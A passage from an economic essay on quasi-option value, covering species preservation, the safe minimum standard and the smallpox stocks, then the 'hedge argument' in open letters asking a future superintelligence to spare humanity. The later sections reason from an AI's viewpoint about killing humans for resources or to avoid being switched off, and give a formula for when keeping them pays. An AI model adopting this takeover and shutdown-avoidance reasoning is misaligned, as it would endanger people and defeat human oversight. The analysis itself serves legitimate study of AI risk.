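All these figures measure what a company would pay. Patients usually gain more from a new drug than its maker earns, and Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, criticise most earlier estimates for leaving out the full benefit to society. But even if society gained a hundred times as much as the company, Costello and Ward's mean would be only about $123 a hectare. The figures also cover only drugs, and a wild relative of a major crop may have far fewer substitutes than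 a plant that might contain some useful chemical.

### When substitutes are a reason to keep more species

When one species can replace another, people also have a reason to keep both, because the one they use now may fail. In *Species Preservation and Biodiversity Value*, Kassar and Lasserre (2004) show that this flexibility has a value of its own. They treat a species as a real option. People use the most valuable species and may keep others in case their relative values change.

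Suppose two crops will each turn out to be worth 150 or 50, with equal probability, and a farmer will grow only the better one. One crop alone is worth 100 on average. If the two always rise and fall together, the second adds nothing. If they vary independently, at least one is worth 150 three times in four, so the pair is worth 125 on average and the second crop adds 25. If one always rises when the other falls, the farmer can always get 150, and the second crop adds 50. Kassar and Lasserre compare a species like this last crop to a share that tends to rise when the rest of the market falls, which investors value as insurance.

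This is consistent with the work on drugs, because each additional backup adds less value and a drug company with 250,000 plants to test already has many. A third independent crop would add 12.5, a fourth 6.25 and a tenth about 0.1. Kassar and Lasserre likewise find that the value of the marginal species falls as the number of species grows. A backup is worth most when there are few others and when it is likely to do well in conditions that ruin the species in use.

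*The Economic Value of Biodiversity Preservation* (Agliardi, Agliardi and Spanjers, 2024) extends this model to species with different costs, growth rates and risks. A farmer earns money from whichever of two species is currently worth more, and pays to maintain the other. The farmer keeps both until the less valuable one falls too far behind, then abandons it. In one example, the farmer would abandon a species in about 50% of the possible combinations of the two values if maintaining it cost 50% of its value, and in 34% if maintaining it cost 30%. These percentages don't measure how often a species would survive.

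Farmers can use market prices to estimate how crop values move together. Agliardi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between wheat and rice, and −0.44 between cherries and Granny Smith apples. The positive correlation makes wheat and rice poor insurance for each other. No such price data exist for a wild plant with no known use.

### Dislike of unknown odds

In the same study, Agliardi and colleagues also modelled a farmer who does not know the probabilities. Economists call this ambiguity, and many people dislike it more than a gamble with known odds. The model represents this dislike by giving bad outcomes extra weight. In one simulation, a farmer who did not mind ambiguity gave a rise and a fall in a species' value equal weights of 0.5, and kept both species in about 44% of situations. That share dropped to 26% when the weight on a rise was 0.45, and to 16% when it was 0.40. The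 dislike of ambiguity counted most against the species with the more volatile value, although volatility normally makes an option worth keeping.

Ambiguity also made subsidies less effective. In a simulation where the farmer could harvest only 90% of the protected species, a 20% subsidy cut the share of situations in which the farmer would abandon the species from 31%, with neither the limit nor the subsidy, to about 17%. With a weight of 0.40 on a rise, the same subsidy made abandonment only 2.4% less likely. Agliardi and colleagues therefore recommend clear and stable conservation rules as well as money.

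Whether dislike of ambiguity counts against a species depends on what the decision-maker fears. Suppose the planner in the forest example knows only that the chance of a useful plant is between 0.15 and 0.35. A planner who fears giving up farm income for a worthless plant will use 0.15, value waiting at 101, and develop. One who fears destroying a valuable drug will use 0.35, value waiting at 129, and keep the forest. Agliardi and colleagues expect producers to reason in the first way. They expect the general public, who tend to see an extinction as a loss, to want more conservation than a neutral calculation would support.

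## Possible future usefulness as a general reason to preserve species

A planner who cannot say how likely a species is to prove useful cannot calculate its quasi-option value (QOV). People who want to save the species often argue simply that society should keep it because it might prove useful one day. Nobody can show that a species will never have a use, but whether society should keep it also depends on how likely a use is, how much it would be worth and what keeping the species costs. Some economists have tried to do without the probability.

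### The safe minimum standard

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the safe minimum standard in a conservation textbook first published in 1952. He argued that society should keep a species' population at a viable size unless the cost is unacceptably high. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, applied the standard to the California condor, a vulture that then had about 50 birds left.

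Ciriacy-Wantrup took his reasoning from game theory. When people do not know the probabilities, they can compare the worst that could happen under each choice and pick the one whose worst outcome is least harmful. Keeping a species usually costs a modest sum, but if it goes extinct, people might lose a future cure for a common disease. On this reasoning, society should keep the species unless doing so costs more than the largest loss its extinction could cause.

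Bishop saw two difficulties with the rule. First, if the largest possible loss from the condor's extinction were $300 million, society would have to spend up to $299,999,999 to prevent it, however unlikely the loss was. People do not follow such a rule when they drive cars or run businesses. Second, the rule assumes that someone can list and value the possible outcomes, but for most species nobody knows the outcomes or their values any better than the probabilities.

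The exception for unacceptable cost is meant to address both problems. Bishop compares it to fire insurance, which householders buy if the premium is small and go without if it is ruinous. The condor's last major nesting area was thought promising for oil and gas, and he estimated that leaving it undeveloped and protecting the condor in other ways cost at most $3 million a year. That was perhaps 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. He thought society, not economists, should decide whether it was too much.

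Bishop expected most species to cost far less to preserve than the few that live on top of a possible oilfield. Ciriacy-Wantrup had argued that the cost is generally small if people act early, because preserving a remnant population is enough. The total could still be large. Bishop cited an estimate of 20,000 threatened plant species worldwide, which would cost $2 billion a year to preserve at $100,000 each. He accepted that the cumulative cost raised important questions for research.

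An analyst using quasi-option value (QOV) needs probabilities for the possible outcomes, and may find that the value of waiting is too low to justify saving the species. The safe minimum standard requires preserving the species unless someone shows that the cost is unacceptable. Bishop preferred the standard because nobody can foresee, even approximately, the outcomes, their values or their probabilities more than a decade or two ahead. He noted that the two approaches led to much the same advice in practice, because economists who favoured cost-benefit analysis could not measure QOV and so gave preservation the benefit of the doubt.

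### Worst outcomes and largest regrets

Economists often restate the case for the standard in terms of regret, meaning the difference between what a choice brought and what the best choice would have brought in the same circumstances. The planner picks the choice with the smallest possible regret. In the running forest example, the figures in millions of dollars are:

| Choice | If the plant is useful | If the plant is useless | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
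|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 220 | 80 | 80 | 30 |

A planner who minimises regret will wait, because developing could turn out 110 worse than waiting, while waiting could turn out only 30 worse than developing. A planner who chooses the option with the best worst-case outcome will develop, because that guarantees 110. The two rules lead to opposite decisions about the same forest, although both ignore probabilities and sound cautious.

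Under the regret rule, the planner waits even if the plant has only one chance in a thousand of being useful, when waiting is worth about 80 on average and developing is worth 110. The choice depends on the value of the best use anyone can imagine, rather than its probability, and almost any value is imaginable for an unstudied plant. The planner waits if the total from waiting would be more than 140 with a useful plant, and develops if it would be less.

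The rule has a stranger defect, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose a speculator offers the planner a third choice, a contract that pays 230 if the plant is useless and nothing if it is useful. The largest regret is now 120 for developing, 150 for waiting and 220 for the contract. The planner therefore turns down the contract but switches from waiting to developing, although nothing about the forest or the farm has changed.

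Bishop later gave up the game-theory defence of the safe minimum standard. In 1991, he and Richard Ready compared two cases involving a species and a disease. In the first, the species certainly contains a cure, but nobody knows whether the disease will break out. The worst outcome is an outbreak after the species has gone extinct, so the cautious choice is to preserve it. In the second, the disease is already here, but nobody knows whether the species contains a cure. The worst outcome is to pay to preserve the species and find no cure, so the cautious choice is to let it go extinct. Ready and Bishop concluded that the safe minimum standard might still be good policy, but that it would need a justification other than game theory.

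Fairness between generations, already raised in Bishop's 1977 paper, is another possible reason to preserve species. People alive today gain from the oil or the farmland, while their descendants risk losing something valuable. This is a moral reason to accept some cost, and it does not depend on a rule about worst cases, but it leaves open how much to accept.

Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm is closer to QOV. He argues that when regulators are unsure how likely an irreversible loss is or when it might happen, they should be willing to pay to keep their options open. The most they should pay is what the option is worth, whereas the safe minimum standard sets the limit at what society can bear. Sunstein's limit is less arbitrary, but regulators need at least rough probabilities to calculate it. Without them, the principle supports paying something to preserve the condor but doesn't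 establish whether $3 million a year is too much.

### Ignorance and probability

In *Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism* (1986), the philosopher Elliott Sober criticized the appeal to undiscovered uses, which he called the argument from ignorance. *The Value of Biodiversity*, a summary of the debate, quotes his objection, "Out of nothing, nothing comes." He argued that knowing nothing about a species is not evidence that it is useful.

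Sober also denied that a small chance of a great loss settles a decision by itself. Airline passengers know their plane might crash, but they board it anyway for a fairly modest benefit. Morrow (2022), in *A Scale Problem with the Ecosystem Services Argument for Protecting Biodiversity*, uses this point to question whether anyone really accepts a duty to prevent every possible future harm.

Conservationists can reply that they know more than Sober allows. Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, holds that arguments from possible future usefulness are really arguments from probability. Past discoveries show how often plants of a given kind have turned out to be useful, so people can have some idea of a plant's prospects without having studied it, just as an insurer can price a policy for a driver it has never met.

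This answers the objection in principle, but the evidence from past discoveries is hard to use. Bishop reports that chemists had tested about 2% of some 200,000 flowering plants for alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes morphine and quinine, and had found 1,000 different ones, or about one for every four plants tested. But most alkaloids never become drugs. For plants already in use, Maier (2012), in *Theories of Biodiversity Value*, reports that people grow about 7,000 of the 320,000 plant species as crops, or roughly 2%.

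Even a 2% chance of being useful is probably too high an estimate for a wild plant that nobody has studied, because farmers have had thousands of years to try promising plants. Morrow points out that the plants people know least about are often rare, remote or difficult to cultivate, which makes them unlikely to become important foods. But chemists can now look for properties that early farmers could not have detected. In the forest example, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a useful plant is above about 21%, so the 2% estimate would need a very large correction to matter.

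In a 2008 book, the philosophers James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny also recommended relying on probabilities instead of mere possibilities. Maier replies that any ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires this, and that Maclaurin and Sterelny never supply the figures. He adds that, by their own admission, searching wild species for drugs pays very poorly. Using probabilities therefore fixes the form of the argument, but leaves it open to the objection that estimates of what one more species is worth are low.

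### One species or many

The odds look better for a large group of species. If each of a thousand species has one chance in a thousand of proving useful, independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Conservationists often have this collective value in mind. *Common ground for biodiversity and ecosystem services* uses the term "option values" more broadly than Weisbrod did, to mean the value of biodiversity in providing uses, often unanticipated, for future generations.

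Grouping species strengthens the case for preserving them when one reserve protects many at once, but not when each needs its own programme, since a thousand programmes cost a thousand times as much as one. If the forest contained about 240 plants that grew nowhere else, each with one chance in a thousand of supplying the drug, the chance of at least one success would reach the 21% needed to justify waiting, whereas with a dozen such plants it would fall far short.

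Several species can also back each other up, though each extra backup adds less. Morrow thinks this gives a very good reason to protect many kinds of pollinating insects, because pollination would be hard to replace. But huge numbers of species could make up a forest or wetland that keeps water clean, so the argument gives hardly any reason to protect a rare herb that does the same job as its neighbours.

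### Pests and parasites

If a possible future use is reason enough to keep a species, it is reason enough to keep almost anything. An attic full of old papers is also irreplaceable and might contain a lost masterpiece, but most people would want some sign of one before paying to store the papers forever.

Maier uses harmful species to support this point. By some estimates, parasites outnumber free-living species four to one, so a policy of preserving every species would mostly preserve parasites. He also criticizes economists for expecting later research to reveal only new benefits. Research could equally show that a species carries a disease that infects people, or that chemists can design a hoped-for drug without the plant.

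Conservationists cannot simply exclude pests from the argument, because some have turned out to be useful. Bishop gives the example of the horseshoe crab. Some American states once paid bounties for killing it, and medical researchers later found that it could help detect bacterial toxins.

The QOV model can handle some harmful species. If researchers discover that a plant is poisonous before it does any damage, the planner can clear the forest, and the only loss is from the delay. If the harm may come before the discovery, it counts against waiting. In the forest example, waiting is worth only $5 million more than developing. If leaving the forest alone brought a one in 200 chance of an epidemic costing $1 billion before the second decision, the expected harm of $5 million would cancel that advantage.

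Possible future usefulness is also a reason for development. Maier notes that investments sometimes bring unexpected benefits or lead to further opportunities that nobody knew about, and a dam or a farm might do the same. The usual answer is that people can build the farm later, if the opportunity lasts, but cannot recreate an extinct plant. This answer goes beyond the claim that the plant might be useful, because it compares what each choice leaves open.

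### After the research

Possible future usefulness is a reason to preserve a species only until research shows that the species has no use. Morrow objects that better science would therefore steadily weaken the case for conservation. Many conservationists would find that perverse, since they think extinction is bad whatever researchers find.

Protection may end well before anyone has proved that the plant is useless. Suppose the plant starts with a one in four chance of being useful, and a study that is right 80% of the time reports that it is not. The chance falls to one in 13. If the planner then faced the same choice with the same sums at stake, developing the land would be better, even though the study could have been wrong.

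Defenders can reply that research never rules out every use, because people's needs and knowledge change. Bishop observes that the bison was the basis of a whole economy for the Plains Indians of the nineteenth century, supplying food, shelter and clothing. In his own time, it was valuable for its place in American history and as breeding stock for beef cattle. Nobody in 1877 could have listed the resources people would want a century later. A plant that fails a test for cancer drugs today may contain something chemists do not yet know how to look for.

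This keeps a species' potential value above zero for ever, but it also means the second decision never has to be made. Maier argues that further study should have a time limit, especially when it is unlikely to succeed and the benefits of development are fairly certain. If hungry farmers could feed themselves from the land, he thinks there might be a strong moral case for a short limit. The plant may still have potential value, but the longer the wait, the more lost benefits that value has to outweigh.

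### The smallpox virus

The World Health Organization (WHO) has faced the same choice over the variola virus, which causes smallpox and which almost everyone was glad to see gone from the wild. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* dates the last natural case to October 1977, in Somalia, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. In 1975, 75 laboratories held frozen samples of the virus, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. By 1984 only two did, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

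In 1994, a WHO committee of ten experts considered whether to destroy the remaining smallpox virus. Kreeger reports in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* that they unanimously judged that the danger of germ warfare or an accidental outbreak outweighed the benefits of research, especially since scientists had alternatives to the live virus. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, set 30 June 1999 as the date for destruction. According to *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*, the two laboratories holding the virus could use it until then to develop diagnostic tests, antiviral drugs and a safer vaccine. The virus was not destroyed by that date, and in 2011 the Assembly postponed the decision again.

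In *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, Weinstein (2011) argues for keeping the virus partly because scientists may still learn from it. Variola can alter the human immune response in complex ways that scientists are only beginning to understand, and further work might require the intact virus. This is close to a pure case of quasi-option value, because the benefit would come from discoveries nobody can yet describe. Weinstein also warns that a laboratory could now recreate smallpox or something like it, so destroying the official stocks would not end the threat.

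*Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* reaches the opposite conclusion. Scientists had largely completed the research that WHO approved, and keeping the virus might give terrorists or hostile governments an excuse to develop biological weapons. If the official stocks were gone, any new case would have to result from a deliberate act. The People's Health Movement, a campaign network that has repeatedly called for destruction, adds in *Smallpox eradication* that inspectors still find ways to improve safety at the two sites.

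Both sides accept that scientists could remake the virus. This weakens the case for destroying the stocks, because destruction would remove less of the danger, and the case for keeping them, because future researchers who needed the virus could rebuild it. The chance of unforeseen discoveries is therefore a poor reason to keep the stocks, unless rebuilding would be slow or the copy unreliable. Research already under way is a better reason. By 2019, according to PHM, WHO's advisory committee saw no need for the live virus in new vaccine work beyond studies already approved. It was divided over diagnostic tests, but still thought the virus necessary for developing antiviral drugs.

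Keeping the smallpox virus carries a risk every year. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brought a one in 10,000 chance of an escape that killed a million people. The research would then have to save more than 100 lives a year on average to be worthwhile. Nobody has a reliable figure for either the risk of an escape or the lives the research would save. Official inspections also cover only the samples that officials know about, and Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, points out that nobody knows what other samples exist.

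The World Health Assembly endorsed keeping the smallpox virus in 2024 and plans to review the matter in 2029, or sooner if necessary, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The stated purposes are to prepare for smallpox and to prevent and treat mpox, a related disease. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list visits to the Russian laboratory in November 2025 and to the American one in April and May 2026.

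Possible future usefulness can justify keeping a species without justifying its freedom, its former numbers or its place in the wild. People who want to keep variola, the smallpox virus, for research do not want smallpox to circulate again. A few frozen vials are enough for them, because the virus would be infectious if someone thawed it correctly. How much has to survive depends on what a later user would need. Preserving condors requires living birds and somewhere for them to nest. For variola research, even the vials may be unnecessary. In 1986, WHO's committee noted that scientists could instead study the virus's genes by copying them into bacteria in a form that would stay inactive.

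## The argument that a superintelligence would keep humans as a hedge

In the smallpox debate, people had to decide whether to keep an organism because they might one day find a use for it. A few writers have asked a future superintelligence to make the same decision about humans. Their hedge argument is that even an AI that cares nothing for humans should keep them, because it may later find a use for them.

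### The letters

Turchin entered the first version of *Message to Any Future AI* for an AI safety prize in November 2017 and was still revising it in September 2021. The message is mainly for a "Young AI", one that is already more capable than people and is improving itself, but is not yet a superintelligence. Many of its roughly 40 arguments for sparing humanity rest on a small chance of a very large gain or loss. The hedge argument, listed among practical uses for humans, is that a mature AI may find a use for them that a young one cannot foresee, so the young one should avoid irreversible steps. Turchin estimates that the message has about a 1% chance of making a dangerous AI safer, and treats it as a last line of defence if better methods fail.

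James Miller, an economist at Smith College, and three co-authors put the hedge argument first in their open letter of March 2023, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*. Under the heading "The Option Value of Not Exterminating Humanity", they tell the AI that if it spares humanity, it may later discover reasons to be glad it did. They credit Turchin with the main steps. They do not define "option value", but the gain they describe comes from learning, so it corresponds to quasi-option value (QOV) rather than option value in Weisbrod's tradition.

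Chakrabarti (2025) reworked the letter as *Epistle to the Successors*, keeping some passages word for word. This version asks the AI to spare people and the whole biosphere they depend on. In a note, Chakrabarti says that talk of expected value assumes the AI has broadly utilitarian values. The argument requires only a weaker assumption, since an AI that wanted only paperclips could still work out the average number of paperclips it would get from each plan, as the planner in the forest example does with dollars.

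These writers hope that developers will train future AI systems on their texts. But if the hedge argument is sound, it applies equally to an AI that has never read it. Turchin accepts that a superintelligence could reach the same conclusions on its own, but worries that it might do so too late.

### An AI that neither loves nor hates humans

Miller and colleagues mostly assume that the AI neither loves nor hates humans, but could use their atoms for something else. They adapted this description from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI. The usual illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no wish to hurt anyone, but it could turn people and the planet they live on into paperclips.

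An AI that loved humans would need no further reason to keep them, while one that hated them would need a use for them that outweighed the loss it saw in their survival. An indifferent AI would gain nothing like existence value from humans, so its reasons for keeping them would have to come from what they could do for its goals. It would be like a planner who cares about the plant in the forest only for the drug it might contain.

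An AI that is indifferent to humans could still kill them. Turchin distinguishes an AI that kills people for their atoms from one that kills them to avoid being switched off. Turchin thinks that for a young AI, being switched off would be about a billion times worse than going without the atoms. The hedge argument therefore has to account for the danger humans pose to the AI, as well as the atoms they are made of.

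### The premises and their support

Set out to match the case for keeping a species, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI does not yet know everything that humans may be good for.
2. It will learn much more, and may then find that humans serve its goals better than anything it could make from their atoms and living space.
3. Destroying humans is irreversible, or costly to reverse.
4. Keeping them in the meantime is cheap.
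5. Therefore the AI should keep them, at least until it knows what they are good for.

The resources that a superintelligence would use to keep humans correspond to the farm income that the planner gives up by waiting. As in the 1974 argument, the prospect of learning can only add to the value of waiting, but whether it adds enough to justify keeping humans depends on how many resources that would take.

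The best support for the first premise is that people have found uses for weaker species they could have destroyed. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, which are sometimes a nuisance or even a danger. Now that people understand pollination, they have a selfish reason to protect bees. Someone who had judged bees before then would have missed one of their main uses. But bees, like the wild relative of maize, are an example picked because the species turned out to be useful.

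A superintelligence seems to fit the model's assumptions about learning better than a government does. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal. Turchin concludes that an AI should put off every irreversible act until it has finished improving itself or has explored and modelled the entire universe, whichever comes first. Most of this learning would be independent, meaning that the AI could study physics or explore space whether or not humans survived. It could learn other things only by observing living people.

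Turchin also uses the prospect of learning to answer the objection that humans might equally turn out to be harmful, so the two small chances could cancel out. Turchin replies that they are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares humans can still kill them later if it finds a reason to, but it cannot reverse killing them. The same reasoning favours leaving the forest alone. It works for any harm the AI would discover in time to prevent.

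Human extinction might be less final for a superintelligence than the loss of a plant species is for a government. Miller and colleagues accept that the AI could perhaps bring humans back, but they expect this to take considerable resources and ask whether the AI is sure that keeping humans would take more. They add that people would trust an AI less if it had destroyed and then recreated them. Turchin offers a stronger reason to doubt that the loss could be undone. An AI with stored human DNA could perhaps make new humans but not recreate the ones it had killed, because each person holds a great deal of unique information. The AI could easily copy this information while the person was alive, but might find it almost impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

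Both texts include a fallback. Miller and colleagues ask an AI determined to kill people to first make sure it can bring them back. Turchin suggests freezing their brains, or scanning them and keeping the data almost forever. These measures are the human equivalent of a seed bank, and an AI that trusted them would have less reason to keep anyone alive.

Turchin calculates that a superintelligence would need little material to keep humans alive. The International Space Station weighs about 300 tons and houses six people, which is 50 tons per person. Turchin assumes that a superintelligence could manage with 10 tons per person, so a habitat for all of humanity would weigh around 100 billion tons. The Earth weighs about 60 billion times as much and makes up roughly half of the easily reached solid material in the inner solar system. The habitat would therefore take less than one part in 100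 billion of that material.

Keeping people on Earth would take far more resources, because the AI would have to leave most of a planet unused. But this would be a shrinking share of the AI's resources as it spread through space. Turchin estimates that if an AI controlled the galaxy, a millionth of its resources would give humans the energy of 100,000 stars. Keeping people would be hardest at the start, when human bodies and other living things would be a convenient source of carbon and energy.

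A young AI would have the most to fear from humans, but Turchin argues that it would still need them, since its computers would stop if nobody ran the power stations. Trying to kill people would also provoke resistance and make them more likely to switch it off. Once it could survive without them, they probably couldn't harm it, for instance if it existed as a cloud of tiny machines somewhere in the ocean. On this view, there is little or no time when killing everyone would be both safe for the AI and useful to it. This assumes that the AI would become self-sufficient and invulnerable at about the same time, and Turchin gives no evidence for that beyond this scenario.

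### What humans might be good for

The argument does not depend on a specific use, but its defenders have proposed several. In one of the humbler proposals, Turchin suggests that humans could sort rubbish, since they repair themselves, reproduce and use little energy, but he admits that nanotechnology could do the work more efficiently. The more serious proposals concern things that a superintelligence might be unable to make for itself.

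One reason a superintelligence might keep humans is for the data they provide. *AI Needs Us?* starts from the idea that some things are too complex to summarise. The shortest computer program that could reproduce a person's life exactly might be as long as a full record of that life. Small causes can also have large effects. Predicting the ninth collision between balls on a billiard table requires allowing for the gravity of a person standing beside it, and predicting the 56th requires allowing for every particle in the universe. If human society is equally unpredictable, an AI that wanted to know what people would do next would have to keep them and observe them.

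This gives some reason to think that a simulation could not fully replace living humans. But it does not show that the AI would want the information, and the essay assumes that a superintelligence would mainly want to learn. Turchin suggests a more practical motive. An AI that expected to meet other AIs in space would want to know the kinds of AI that civilisations tend to build. It could investigate this by simulating human history many times, which would be harder if it had destroyed humanity early on.

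Humans might also notice the AI's mistakes. In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin address a paperclip-making AI that they suspect of running our world as a simulation. They cite AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human but could blunder when researchers added one or two meaningless stones to the board. Nobody had seen this weakness from inside the system, and Miller and Turchin argue that a mind built differently can best spot such errors. One of them, for example, felt mentally unchanged after a stroke but still asked relatives to watch for lapses. They also offer to look for weaknesses in the AI's plans before an enemy does. But they ask the AI to improve human intelligence first, which suggests that they doubt people would be much help at their current intelligence.

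Another proposal is that an AI without consciousness would keep humans to study theirs. Turchin points out that such an AI could not tell by looking inward whether experiences like pain are an illusion or something it could use. Scanning a brain into a computer might not preserve these experiences, so the AI would need living people to study. Turchin also considers more exotic possibilities, such as that the universe needs conscious observers to exist in its present form. He gives none of these ideas more than about one chance in 1,000, but thinks that is enough to justify keeping humans, since doing so would take so few resources. Miller and colleagues appeal to consciousness in a different way, arguing that if the AI is not sentient, its preferences should count for much less than those of humans. This is a moral claim, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to act on.

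Humans might also be useful to an AI in its dealings with other civilisations. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* draws on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which advanced civilisations are rare but expand so fast that the light from their expansion has not yet reached Earth. An AI that accepted this model would expect to meet some of them eventually, perhaps after hundreds of millions of years. Turchin thinks it could then trade its knowledge of humans, or sell the humans themselves to a benevolent AI. Miller and colleagues suggest that humans could act as ambassadors, and Miller and Turchin suggest that the AI could practise diplomacy on them. Chakrabarti adds that humans are a real example of an evolved intelligent species, and so might help the AI to understand others.

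### Reasons that do not depend on learning

The letters mix the hedge argument with other kinds of reasons. One way to separate them is to ask which reasons would still hold if the AI were certain to learn nothing more before it had to make a permanent decision about humans.

| Reason for keeping humans | If the AI will learn nothing more |
|---|---|
| It may discover a use for them | Disappears, apart from any chance of a use that it already counts |
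| They keep its power supply running | Remains |
| It can take a share of what they produce | Remains |
| Others may judge it by how it treats them | Remains |
| It may be in a simulation that tests how it treats them | Remains |

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025) develops the point about production with a model in which an AI that wants to acquire as much as possible often stops short of taking everything. If several AIs compete and people can move between them, an AI that takes too much loses its people to a rival. An AI with no rivals has what economists call an encompassing interest, like a ruler who lives on taxes and does better when his subjects prosper. This reason for keeping humans depends on what they already produce, so it is not option value.

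The wish to look trustworthy is harder to classify. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that an AI that has destroyed its creators risks having other civilisations take it for a ruthless maximiser, and punish it or refuse to deal with it. Sparing humans would take few resources and hedge against this. Like fire insurance, the hedge is worth having even if its holder learns nothing more about the risk. In Turchin's similar argument about simulations, the AI has at least a 50% chance of being in one, with a 10% chance that the simulation tests its behaviour and a 10% chance that such a test is about whether it harms its creators. Together, these give a 0.5% chance that killing humans would get the AI switched off.

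Learning would add a gain to these reasons too, and only that gain is QOV. An AI that kept humans until it found out whether any other civilisation existed could drop the precaution if there were none.

If an AI already knows that it wants data about humans, or someone to check its plans, it can count these as ordinary benefits, even if it is unsure how large they are. They add to quasi-option value only if the AI might later learn something about them that would change its decision about keeping humans.

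Adding reasons of both kinds strengthens the overall case for keeping humans but can reduce the option value, as the foreign payment for preservation did in the forest example. If an AI already had enough reason to keep humans, later information could change its decision only by showing that it would do better without them.

### An AI unsure of its own goals

In one variant, the AI is uncertain about its own goals as well as about what humans can do. Miller and colleagues suggest that training might have given it goals that differ from the ones it seems to have, or that it might have hidden some of its goals from itself for strategic reasons, such as to keep an enemy from discovering and exploiting them. They ask the AI not to destroy humanity until it is extremely confident that it understands itself.

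Turchin argues that an AI should keep its creators alive because they know what they meant it to do, and if it kills them, it may never find out what its real goal is. It should not tamper with their minds either, since that might damage the evidence. This is a more definite reason to keep certain people than an unspecified future use, though good records of what they intended might serve the same purpose.

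The variant also increases what the AI could lose by destroying humanity. Suppose the AI is indifferent to humans as far as it knows, but there is one chance in a hundred that its real goal is human well-being. If that is its goal, destroying humanity would ruin almost everything it was trying to achieve, rather than deprive it of one useful resource among many.

The argument for waiting applies directly to an AI that has a fixed goal it does not fully understand, because it would be learning what it already wants. *Optionality Preservation* relies partly on a different case, in which the AI expects its goal to change. On this account, an AI that can modify itself cannot be sure that its current goals are the best ones, so it should keep many different futures open. But an AI that wants only paperclips has no obvious reason to prepare for a time when it might want something else. By its present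 standards, it would do better to prevent the change. Turchin's advice to a young AI includes keeping its goals stable while it improves itself.

Miller and colleagues also suggest that the AI might one day discover a universal morality in which biological life has value. This too would give the AI a reason to wait only if it already wanted to act morally, or if it expected to want that later and cared about what it would want then.

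### What the AI would have to keep

If the argument works, humans continue to exist, but not necessarily in large numbers. A critical reply, which reuses the title *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* but gives reasons not to preserve humanity, accepts that a small, genetically viable population might be a sensible hedge. It argues that a few thousand three-toed sloths would be plenty to conserve the species, and proposes keeping a similar number of humans in a space habitat, where the AI could turn off the life support if they caused trouble.

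A handful of captives might be enough for an AI to study consciousness, but some of the other proposed uses would require more. A few thousand people in a habitat could not show an AI how a society of billions behaves, and people who feared for their lives might be poor critics of its plans. *Optionality Preservation* argues that an AI should value human freedom because free people produce more new ideas, but this argument would protect them only while they continued to do so.

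The protection would not have to last, either. Chakrabarti asks only for a delay, perhaps of hundreds of years, and *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* offers at best "a conditional and temporary reprieve". The same essay accepts that the AI might keep people at bare subsistence, with no political power and little technology, while it expanded through space without them. It adds that, on some moral views, such a long and joyless survival might be worse than a quick end.

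## How much the hedge would be worth to a superintelligence

The hedge argument is that keeping humans would take few resources, and there is a small chance that an AI would find a very valuable use for them. An AI that took this at face value would multiply that chance by the value of the use, and keep humans if the product exceeded the value of the resources. This overestimates the benefit of keeping humans, because an AI that had destroyed them might still get most of what they could have provided from something else, or might bring them back.

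### The most the AI could lose

Let p be the probability that the AI discovers a use for humans, V what they would be worth in that use, and S what the best substitute would be worth. Let R be what the AI would give up to recreate humans after destroying them, and K what it would give up to keep them in the meantime. The AI measures V, S, R and K in whatever it cares about, such as paperclips.

If the AI has kept humans when it discovers the use, it gets V. If it has destroyed them, it can take the substitute and get S, or recreate humans and get V − R, and it will choose whichever is better. It therefore loses V minus the larger of S and V − R, which is the same as the smaller of V − S and R. This loss occurs only with probability p, so the hedge is worth

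p × min(V − S, R)

where min means the smaller of the two amounts. The AI should keep humans only if this exceeds K. If the substitute is at least as good as humans, the AI loses nothing and the hedge is worthless.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.01, V is 1,000, S is 990 and R is 50. Multiplying p by V values the hedge at 10. But the substitute would deliver only 10 less than humans could have, so the hedge is worth 0.01 × 10, or 0.1. If keeping humans took resources worth 1, the AI would keep them if it used the first figure and destroy them if it used the second.

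| Situation (invented numbers, p = 0.01) | V − S | R | Value of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute, and no way to recreate humans | 1,000 | Unlimited | 10 |
| No substitute, but the AI can recreate humans | 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Good substitute, and no way to recreate humans | 10 | Unlimited | 0.1 |
| Good substitute, and the AI can recreate humans | 10 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Good substitute, and recreation is cheap | 10 | 2 | 0.02 |
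| Substitute as good as humans | 0 | Any | 0 |

The hedge is a quasi-option value. In the example, learning of the use is worth 10 to an AI that still has humans and 9.9 to one that has destroyed them, so the hedge is worth 0.1.

The letters compare the cost (K) of keeping humans, or in Chakrabarti's epistle the whole biosphere, with the cost (R) of resurrecting them later. But the AI incurs K for certain and R only if it finds a use for them, so it should compare K with p × R, where p is the probability of finding a use. If p is 0.01, the hedge can be worthwhile only if recreating humans costs more than 100 times as much as keeping them.

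The formula assumes that the AI would discover the use whether or not humans survived, which lowers the estimated value of the hedge. If the AI could discover the use only by observing living people, then after destroying them it would never learn of the use, so it wouldn't look for a substitute or a way to bring them back. It would lose all of V, and the hedge would be worth 10 again.

### Minds designed for the job

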